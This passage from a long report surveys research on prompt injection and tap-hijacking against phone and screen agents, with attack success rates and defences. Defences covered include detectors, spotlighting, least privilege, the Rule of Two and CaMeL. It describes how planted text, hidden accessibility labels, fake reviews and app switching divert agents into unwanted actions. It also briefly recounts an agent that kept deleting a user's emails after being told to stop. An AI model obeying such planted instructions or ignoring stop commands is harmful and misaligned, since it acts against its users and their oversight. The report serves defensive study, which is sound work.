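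Other weaknesses have no good fix so far. An agent can mask the areas of a screenshot that the hardware hides, but the researchers call this a workaround. Android also has no trusted mark that third-party agents could use to tell a genuine page from a copy. The researchers suggest keeping sensitive data out of shared memory and files to counter the theft of typed text through the accessibility interface. This seems unlikely to help, because the malicious app in their attack receives the text from Android itself.

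They also recommend asking the user to confirm risky actions, but the choice of which actions to confirm has to depend on what each action does. If the model decides which actions are risky, an attacker who controls its input can make a payment look routine.

Reporting the flaws was difficult. The five projects had more than 37,000 stars in total on the code-sharing site GitHub, but none had a dedicated channel for security reports. The researchers contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, whose security teams don't normally cover open-source projects of this kind, and then tried the projects' public contacts and outside reporting services.

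### Taps that land in the wrong app

Some attacks work without deceiving the model about what is on the screen. An agent captures the screen, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then taps. Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that spot by then. If a phone call comes in while the agent is choosing, a tap meant to send a message can answer the call instead.

*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious app can cause such mix-ups on purpose. After the agent looks at the screen but before it taps, the malicious app brings another app to the front, so the tap lands on that app instead. The malicious app needs none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous to do this. In tests on six open-source agents, the average delay between looking and tapping ranged from about 4 to 15 seconds, which left plenty of time for the switch.

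The researchers tried to make each agent carry out 15 unwanted tasks, such as sending a text message, installing an app or buying something. Every agent did at least 10, and two did all 15. The malicious app contained no code to do these tasks itself, and none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged it.

Confirmation dialogs helped until the researchers adapted the attack. The six agents accepted an unexplained request to confirm file deletion in only 1 of 60 trials, but in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first displayed a plausible reason for deleting files. Restricting an agent to certain apps, which developers intend as a safety measure, made the attack more reliable. When an agent landed in an unexpected app, it tended to go straight back to the permitted one, which was the attacker's, so the attack could continue.

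In the basic version of this attack, the model makes a reasonable decision about the screen it saw, so training it to ignore planted instructions wouldn't help, but checking the screen again just before tapping probably would. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added such a check and other protections to an agent called Mobile-Agent-v2. Pop-ups that appeared just before a tap and invisible layers that intercepted it had each succeeded in ten out of ten trials, and neither succeeded afterwards. Planted on-screen text went from ten successes in ten trials to two. The check still leaves a short gap before the tap, which would close completely only if the operating system tied each tap to the intended app.

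### Text in the accessibility tree

Many agents rely more on the accessibility tree than on screenshots because the tree takes less compute to process and identifies buttons and text fields more reliably. Each app supplies much of the tree's text for its own part of the screen, and that text doesn't have to match what the user sees.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested the consequences in August 2026 by planting instructions at nine entry points, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries, notes and overlays. At eight of the nine, the agent was instructed to leave its task, look up the phone's build number in the settings and include it in its answer. The build number is harmless, but reporting it shows that the agent went into another app on a stranger's instructions.

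The researchers ran 420 trials on physical phones with two frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Attacks succeeded more often with Gemma than with Qwen, especially in Mobile-Use. Averaged over the entry points, the success rates in MobileRun were 82.2 percent with Gemma and 54.4 percent with Qwen. In Mobile-Use, they were 75.0 and 15.0 percent.

Mobile-Use with Qwen took at least one unauthorised step in 27.5 percent of trials, nearly twice as often as it completed the attack.

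One entry point was an app that displayed ordinary text but added an instruction only to the accessibility tree. With MobileRun, this worked in 95 percent of trials with Gemma and 65 percent with Qwen. Overlays worked less often, succeeding in 75 percent of trials with Gemma and 20 percent with Qwen when they appeared in the browser the agent was using. When the agent was busy in a different app, those rates dropped to 50 and 5 percent.

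When a user asked MobileRun to summarise a grocery list containing an attacker's instructions, the attack succeeded in 90 percent of trials with either model. A plausible reason that unrelated pop-ups succeeded less often is that an agent can dismiss them as interruptions, but it has to read the list to do its job. MobileRun can also consult stored guides to particular apps, and when the researchers altered a guide, the agent followed it in all 20 trials. An attacker would first need access to the stored guide to alter it.

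Giving the agent a screenshot as well had mixed results as a remedy for hidden text, which would be in the tree but not in the picture. When MobileRun used Gemma and planned its steps in advance, adding screenshots reduced the success rate from 89 to 62 percent. Without a separate planning stage, the rate rose from 85 to 90 percent. With Qwen, it fell in both modes, by 7 and 12 percentage points.

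Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest labelling each piece of text with the app it came from and whether the user can see it. They also suggest having the agent check any move into another app against the original request. They have not yet tested these defences across their benchmark. The success rates are rough, because each combination of entry point, model and settings had only five trials, all on one family of Android devices. Leftovers from earlier trials, such as a settings page that was already open, may have made some attacks easier.

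### Posts and reviews on the screen

An attacker who can't get an app onto someone's phone may still be able to post text that appears on its screen, such as a product review or comment. Screen agents have to read such text to be useful, for example when a user asks what reviewers think of a phone's battery.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often text of this kind diverts an agent. They began with 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Their software located the areas where users can write, composed text to suit each place and drew it in the app's own style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots, each paired with a harmless task for the agent and a different action that the attacker wanted. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the attacker's action.

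All five models Guo and colleagues tested were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 23.0 percent for the largest Qwen3-VL model to 30.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Success depended more on the attacker's aim than on the model. Prompting the agent to wait or follow a link worked up to 88 percent of the time, while getting it to go back a page or type something rarely worked. Success rates also varied by app, averaging 43 percent on Amazon and 20 percent on TikTok. Guo and colleagues attribute such differences to how much of the screen other users' text takes up.

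They also tested whether a filter could catch altered screenshots by looking for signs of tampering. In a sample of 200, how realistic a screenshot looked had practically no relation to whether the attack worked, so filtering out the clumsiest ones would not remove the most dangerous. In a separate test, a model judging whether screenshots were authentic caught 59 percent of the altered ones but also rejected 35 of the 96 genuine ones, enough false alarms to make an agent very annoying to use.

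The study is more realistic than the others in that the attacker needs only the ability to post, but it is less realistic in other ways. Each agent made a single decision about a still image, so it is unknown whether it would have corrected its mistake on the next screen or gone on to do real damage. The study also left out models built specifically for operating screens. The researchers didn't measure how often the same models chose a wrong action on the unaltered screenshots, so some of the successful attacks may be ordinary errors that happened to match what the attacker wanted.

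### From research frameworks to the assistants in phones

These experiments mostly show what can go wrong in research software, and several did not use a real phone. *MobileProbe* (2026), *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) and *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) all used Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. *GhostEI-Bench* was an early test of deceptive dialogs and fake text-message notifications that appear while an agent is working.

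Excluding cases where the agent simply failed at the task, Chen and colleagues found that attacks at least partly succeeded against GPT-5 in 16.4 percent of cases and against the other models in 40 percent or more. These are 2025 models, and much stronger ones are now available. The figures include harmful requests from the user, which made up 24 of the 110 test cases, as well as attacks by outsiders.

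Emulators and research frameworks are good for finding weaknesses, but a success rate measured on them is weak evidence of how vulnerable Siri or Samsung's Bixby is. Zhang and colleagues excluded built-in agents and iPhones from their conclusions for this reason. They note that iOS gives apps no comparable way to draw over one another. This would rule out the overlay attacks in the form they tested, though a hostile product review could still appear on the screen.

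The best evidence on commercial assistants comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested nine agents in May 2025, five of them research frameworks and four of them commercial products. The commercial products included assistants that phone makers had built into their devices, which the researchers tested on retail phones. They withheld the products' names.

Planted on-screen text had no effect on three of the four commercial agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that these products rely more on fixed rules and less on the language model, so planted text has less to influence. The fourth agent followed the text in eight of ten trials when it worked from screenshots and in none when it worked from a structured description of the screen.

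The commercial agents were more exposed to apps that interfered with their taps or impersonated other apps. Invisible overlays diverted the taps of two agents, and pop-ups also diverted the taps of two. All four could open a counterfeit app in place of the real one. In one test, a counterfeit of a Chinese navigation app received the start and destination of the user's route, which could easily be their home and workplace. The research frameworks given the same test avoided the counterfeit because they opened apps by tapping icons, but they mistook copied icons for the real ones.

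Two phone makers acknowledged the findings. Built-in assistants have since changed. Siri AI lets a language model choose its actions, so it may lack the protection that fixed rules gave assistants in 2025.

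## How often attacks succeed, and what training and filtering change

The same hostile text can redirect an agent on one run but not the next, because a language model's output varies and the agent may take a different route through the task. Researchers therefore run many attacks and report the attack success rate, the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In 2026, published rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 alone ranged from zero to 91 percent. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted, which defences they switched on and how hard they attacked.

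### What counts as a success

The August 2026 benchmark *MobileWorldSafety* shows where such a rate comes from, because its researchers published the count of every outcome. It has 142 tasks in 13 Android apps running on emulators. In each task, a user asks for something harmless, and the researchers have planted instructions in material that the agent would normally encounter. When the agent stops, a program checks the state of the phone, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address. If that check is inconclusive, a language model reads the log and decides the outcome. The model agreed with human reviewers in 92 percent of 76 such cases.

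Each run ends in one of five ways. In 142 runs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the agent carried out the whole attack in 76, carried out part of it in 11, resisted and finished the user's task in 39, resisted but didn't finish the task in 4, and never reached the planted text in 12.

The researchers count partial attacks as successes because the agent has already departed from what the user wanted. They exclude the 12 runs in which the agent never met the attack. On this basis, attacks succeeded in 87 of the remaining 130 runs, or 66.9 percent. Counting only completed attacks would give 58.5 percent, and dividing the 87 successes by all 142 tasks would give 61.3 percent.

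The choice of denominator matters more for weaker agents. MAI-UI-8B, a small model built to operate screens, failed to reach the planted text in 53 of its runs. The researchers exclude those runs, which gives an attack success rate of 40.4 percent. Counting all tasks lowers the rate to 25.4 percent and makes the agent look safer only because it failed to reach the attack.

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. *MobileWorldSafety* counts a task as safely completed only if the agent also resisted the attack. If the agent does both the user's task and the attacker's, the attack counts as successful.

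| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks safely completed | Runs that never reached the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 30.0% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 46.8% | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 43.2% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 44.2% | 22 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 44.3% | 50.9% | 36 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 40.4% | 47.2% | 53 |

*(Both percentages leave out the runs in the last column.)*

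The first four models are general-purpose, and all of them carried out attacks more often than they safely finished the user's task. The last two specialise in operating screens, and the researchers attribute these models' lower attack rates largely to weak performance. The rate already excludes runs that never reached the attack, but weakness could still lower it. The runs in which a weak agent reaches the attack may be the simpler ones, and an agent that struggles with the user's task may also fail at the attacker's.

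The planted text came by five routes: direct messages, web pages, community posts, stored records such as invoices and calendar events, and the responses of outside tools. All six agents were least likely to follow instructions in tool responses. Direct messages worked well against all the general-purpose models, perhaps because an email or text message carries some implied authority.

The researchers also sorted the attacks into seven kinds of harm. Attacks easily led most agents to disclose sensitive information, disrupt the user's work or fabricate content. The researchers suggest that the last two look much like ordinary office tasks. Attacks that would cost the user money succeeded much more often on Gemini 3 Pro than on the other agents.

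These results are for models from the autumn of 2025 and earlier in 2026, tested without extra safety instructions, so they probably overstate the risk from current products. They also depend on the attacker and especially on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 47.5 percent of the attacks here, but in browser tests by its developer, Anthropic, the rate was 13.8 percent for the model alone and 1.9 percent with improved safeguards.

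### Attacks that follow the agent's route

A fixed benchmark places its attack text at one point in each task. Two agents given the same shopping task may visit different pages, and the one that misses the attack text can look safer. Excluding such runs avoids counting them as resisted attacks, but it doesn't show how the agent would have responded to one.

*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by planting the attack on a screen the agent visits. The software watches the agent carry out a task and picks a screen where it is about to make a consequential decision. Most steps are routine navigation, and text planted there is unlikely to change much. The software then writes text to suit the app and revises it until the attack works or the testing budget runs out.

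The benchmark, from November 2026, has 83 attacks in 12 apps, and 47 of the attacks involve more than one app. In 44 of the 83 attacks, the instructions are in ordinary content such as an email or a social media post. The other 39 use a fake dialog box inside a third-party app. About a third of the attacks aim to expose information, a third to alter something, and a third to stop something from working.

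Jin and colleagues left out text drawn over other apps, because it needs a permission that Android doesn't grant by default. They also left out notifications, which disappear quickly and hold little text.

Across three types of agent, the adaptive attacks succeeded more often than attacks written by people. They also beat unrevised attacks written by a language model and earlier automated methods that the researchers had adapted to phones. A good score on a fixed benchmark may therefore partly reflect the route the agent took.

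The attacker had a good deal of help in this comparison, because the software could observe every step of the agent's work and fully controlled the emulated phone, which it used to insert the text and check the result. The finished attack doesn't require that visibility or control, but an outsider would have trouble developing it without a copy of the agent to practise on.

### From one attempt to many

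A success rate of 1 percent sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding (p) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (k), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50 percent at the 69th attempt.

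Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100, whereas independent attempts would have produced rates of 38 and 99 percent.

The formula overshoots because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are impossible to hijack and attacks on the other half succeed 2 percent of the time. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have only a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and no number of attempts can raise that chance above 50 percent. The formula also overshoots because repeating the same attack on the same model tends to produce the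 same result.

An attacker who learns from each failure does better on later attempts than the formula predicts. But if the failures alert the developer, the attacker may not get many more attempts.

An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's tests of that model, gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, an email read by a million people's agents would mislead about a thousand agents on average. The average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the number misled may vary widely from one email to another. The agents of one product usually run the same model, so most hostile emails might mislead almost none of them, while a rare one might mislead nearly all.

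### Training models to resist

Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training the model. They typically build practice tasks with hostile instructions in emails, web pages or files, and reward the model for ignoring those instructions and finishing the task.

Training can't simply teach a model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because users often want the agent to follow some of them. If a parent asks an agent to do whatever a school's letter requires, the agent has to follow the instructions in the letter. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write instructions that resemble those.

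The clearest evidence on training comes from testing models without their developers' other protections against injection. Gray Swan runs one such test, created with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they tended to work on several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment.

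Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 1.0 percent of cases, compared with 4.8 percent for Opus 5 and 6.5 percent for the earlier Fable 5. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2 percent, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. The results favour Anthropic's own models, but Gray Swan ran the tests. It apparently tested the rival models as the public gets them, so they may have had extra protections.

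In a late 2025 test that The Decoder described, attack success rates against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 92 percent. That test allowed up to 100 attempts, so the drop to the 2026 figures is not a measure of progress.

A model's score can also get worse when the test improves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. By September, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8 percent, and the reported results by then included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

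Attacks succeed most often when agents work through a screen. Fable 5.1's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent when it operated a computer by its screen, 0.3 percent in coding and zero when it called tools. The phone agents in *MobileWorldSafety* were also hardest to mislead through tools. These results favour structured app actions over screen automation, although the difference could come from either the format or how much the models were trained on each.

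The largest measured improvement has also been in screen work. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and VentureBeat reported that a single attack through the screen succeeded against it 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In the September test, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios.

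The February percentages correspond exactly to 11 and 8 out of 14, so the two tests probably used a similar set of scenarios. The attacker may have changed between tests, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but a fall from 11 scenarios to 2 in seven months is large.

Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work, had improved too. This matters because developers often choose cheap models to summarise email, where much of the hostile text arrives.

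Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injected instructions and refusing malicious users are evidently separate skills, so a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

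Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of training on injections, because models also differ in many other ways. But general ability probably doesn't explain why some models follow fewer attacks. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Gemini 3 Pro followed more attacks than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, partly because Pro got further into its tasks.

Letting a model reason at length before it acts doesn't reliably help either. In Anthropic's screen tests, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 3.57 to 0.18 percent, but in a harder coding test it raised the rate from 85 to 91 percent. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse with reasoning in *MobileWorldSafety*, at 57.9 percent compared with 51.2 percent without it, though a gap that small could easily be chance. Most of the extra cases were partial attacks. *MobileWorldSafety* suggests that a model that reasons for longer may try to reconcile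 a suspicious instruction with the user's request, while a model without reasoning would give up.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the text it reads. In spotlighting, the harness marks text from outside sources, either at its beginning and end or throughout, and the developer's standing instructions tell the model to treat marked text as information and never follow orders in it. Spotlighting takes little work to add and can be used with any model.

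However, as with any label, the model may not give the marks the weight the developer intended. Screenshots are also harder to mark, because a stranger's comment and the app's own buttons appear in the same image, and the harness must first work out which parts are untrusted.

*MobileWorldSafety* tests a simpler version of spotlighting, which tells the model to treat content from the phone's apps as untrusted but does not mark individual passages. The attack success rate fell from 51.6 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9 to 41.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

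The counts behind these percentages are less encouraging, because the extra instruction mostly made the agents stop when they met something suspicious, instead of ignoring it and continuing the task. With the instruction, Qwen carried out 17 fewer attacks but safely finished only two more tasks. The number of tasks it abandoned after resisting the attack rose from 2 to 20. Gemini carried out 22 fewer attacks, finished five more tasks and abandoned 14 more.

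An agent that leaves an errand unfinished does much less harm than one that gives away a password. But anyone who can post a comment could then stop the agent from working, which is itself an attack. Users whose errands often go unfinished may also look for a less cautious agent.

### Detectors and false alarms

The harness can also pass incoming text to a detector, a separate model that looks for hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. Anthropic calls its own detectors probes and runs them in many of its products. A detector can be smaller and cheaper to run than the agent's main model, and the developer can update it without retraining that model.

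Detectors are weakest against text that looks normal on its own, like the bunq payment description and the EchoLeak email. A detector that checks each item separately may lack information about what the user will ask or what the agent can do.

The rarity of attacks causes another problem. Suppose that a detector catches 99 percent of hostile items and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and that one item in 10,000 is hostile. The expected results for 10,000 items are:

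- 0.99 correct alarms, from the one hostile item
- 99.99 false alarms, from the 9,999 harmless items

The detector therefore raises about 101 alarms, of which one is real. Although it is 99 percent accurate in both respects, about 99 percent of its alarms are false. To raise only about one false alarm for each real one, it could wrongly flag only one harmless item in 10,000.

Hostile text is even rarer on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions aimed at AI systems on about eight pages in a million. To catch those eight, the same detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 pages.

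If an agent reads 200 items a day, the detector would raise about two false alarms daily. If each one stopped the task, the agent would be unreliable. If the agent instead asked the user for permission each time, the user would soon learn to tap "allow" automatically. A developer can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

Running a second detector on the flagged items can help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about one real alarm and one false one would remain from the original 101. But detectors trained on similar examples are likely to share some mistakes, and an attacker who can get past one may well get past both.

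Anthropic's auto mode tries to avoid this by checking at two different points. Its probes examine what comes in, and a separate classifier examines the action the agent is about to take, so an attack has to get past both. Each check still only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, unlike a fixed rule in ordinary software, which holds whatever the model outputs.

### Safeguards on and off

Anthropic reported results with and without these safeguards in September. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, a Gray Swan system that learns to improve its attacks, had 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts each. The figures below are for the models with reasoning on. Coding isn't phone work, but these tests provide the best evidence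 of how well an agent's defences withstand repeated attacks.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
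| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

*(Safeguards are the probes alone for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browsing.)*

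The safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded much more than the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the otherwise successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. The scenario count is the number that matters if one success can do the damage and the attacker can try 200 times, though the share of successful attempts is more informative when each attempt takes substantial resources or is likely to expose the attacker.

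In computer use, the probes did not change the attack success rate for these two models because very few attacks succeeded without them. For Fable 5, the probes reduced the rate from 2.50 to 1.93 percent.

The browsing result is the most impressive, but the real success rate could still be above zero. If attacks worked in 2.7 percent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 110 would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20. The attacks were also aimed at an older model and did not adapt to auto mode. The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 earlier browser scenarios. The September attacks then succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with its safeguards off.

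Safeguards can also vary a lot in quality. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards, and 1.4 percent with the improved ones.

Detectors for different dangers can interfere with one another. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like a hacking attempt, a classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, the classifier passed 95 percent of requests to Opus 4.8, and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. With the stronger attacker, the classifier passed on about 64 percent, and again all the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8.

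So a safeguard against misuse by users seems to have made the product easier for strangers to hijack. But Fable 5.1 may be less resistant to attack than its perfect record suggests, because it answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and those may have contained the milder attacks. Anthropic said it was working on how its classifiers interact.

### Attackers who adapt

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past published defences against prompt injection by adapting their attacks to those defences. Anthropic cites their paper as a warning against testing with a fixed set of attacks. A defence can do well against known attacks because its developer, or the model's training, has already taken account of them.

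Developers have since started to include adaptive attackers in their own tests. In these tests, newer models are usually harder for a given attacker to mislead, but the attackers keep improving too. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against an unchanged Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent.

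In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. That result greatly understated what a better attacker could do seven months later.

New kinds of task can have a similar effect. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, is a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in such findings, reports successful attacks on models from every leading developer, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company knows of no other benchmark on which an attack has succeeded against that model, so shorter tests may have missed weaknesses that appear in longer work.

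The Decoder reported that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A year of model improvements has made attacks much harder in many tests, but OpenAI's statement still stands.

Anthropic considers its stronger attacker, Shade, much more dangerous than a real one. Shade trains on the same scenarios it will attack and gets 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent and risk being caught each time they try. This is a fair point about an agent that a company runs privately, but it is less reassuring about a consumer product. An attacker can install the same agent, rehearse on their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did with Gemini, and then attack the victim with only the version that worked.

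## Limiting what a misled agent can do

An attacker who can test attacks on a copy of an agent will sometimes find text that misleads it, so a careful developer assumes that some injections will succeed and limits the harm they can do. The most dependable limits are deterministic controls, rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. These rules still apply after an attacker has misled the model, but they don't make it harder to mislead.

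### Giving the agent less access

The oldest such control is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Tymshare broke this rule when it let its compiler write to a whole directory. An agent that only checks a calendar doesn't need permission to send mail, and without that permission, a malicious calendar invitation can't make it send any.

An agent that signs in as the user can often do everything the user can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. A narrower permission might let the agent write drafts but not send them.

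Limits on an agent have to be enforced outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces the limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each tool gets its own channel, and the agent can use a channel only if it holds a capability for it, much as Hardy proposed for files. The tests include a simulated attacker with full control of the agent, since the limits should hold even then.

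Least privilege works better for an agent with one narrow job than for a personal assistant, whose next task might involve any app. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards. That suits a one-off task, but an agent that updates the calendar from the inbox every morning needs lasting access to both.

A user can also give the agent a separate account with little in it. An agent with its own mailbox can leak only what people have sent to that mailbox. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. In this mode, the agent can compare train fares but can't change a booking or look up an old order.

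### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing data

A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a virtual computer with its own files and restricted network access. A misled agent can damage what is inside the sandbox but not the user's other files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A sandbox doesn't stop data from leaving through a channel it allows. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. Developers can therefore restrict data to a list of approved recipients and websites. These lists need upkeep, as the lapsed domain in the ForcedLeak case showed.

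An attacker can also steal data by getting the agent to open a web address that contains it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers stop agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already publicly indexed. An address containing stolen data is almost certainly new, so the rule blocks it. The rule also blocks many links that users want opened, such as those for viewing a private shared document or confirming a booking.

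### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work alone. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them.

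Meta gives an example of an agent that restricts each property:

| Restricted property | Meta's example | How the developer restricts it | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A coding agent inside a company | Filters data by author | Freely use material from outsiders |
| Private data | A web research assistant | Runs the browser in a sandbox without the user's logins | Look anything up in the user's accounts |
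| Changes and communication | A travel assistant | Asks a person to confirm every action and limits which links it opens | Book a trip while the user is asleep |

An email agent could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by sending new mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. With the first option, the agent couldn't handle an enquiry from a new customer, and it would still be exposed if an attacker took over a trusted sender's account.

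The rule applies to a single session. Meta treats a new session as a clean start because the model's input is empty, but an agent with long-term memory may carry malicious instructions over from an earlier session, as the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT showed.

Following the rule doesn't prevent every kind of harm. The bunq assistant, for example, delivered its phishing message by answering a question. Meta says the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. It also says some popular uses fit the rule poorly, such as background work where a request for approval would be disruptive or useless.

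### Separating the plan from the reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use untrusted content without letting that content determine its actions. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with one language model for planning and another for reading. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and the reading model, which handles that text, has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan and records where each piece of data came from.

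Suppose the user asks the agent to send a booking form to the address given in the guesthouse's email.

1. The planner receives the request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address, fetches the form and sends it to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the email in a variable, which is a named container for data. The planner can refer to the variable but can't see the email.
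3. The interpreter gives the email to the reader and asks which address should receive the form. It accepts only an email address as the answer.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted, because it came from an outsider's email. It also keeps a record of who may read the form.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address and the form against a rule for outgoing data.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the reader may be misled, but it can only return an address, and the program has no step that opens a bank statement. This prevents what Apple calls action poisoning, where an attacker changes which actions the agent takes.

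The attacker can still try data poisoning by getting the reader to return the wrong address, which the rule in step 5 is meant to catch. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can let data leave if either the decision to send and the details that matter come from trusted sources, or every recipient already has permission to read the data. The address in the email isn't trusted, so the interpreter stops and asks the user unless the address's owner already has permission to read the form. If the user had typed the address, the interpreter could send the form without asking.

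The labels follow the data as the agent combines it. Anything made partly from untrusted material counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft, report that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, reduce task completion by up to 30 percent. In return, the software blocks every action that breaks its rules or sends it to a person for approval. This guarantee depends on the developer labelling the data correctly and writing suitable rules.

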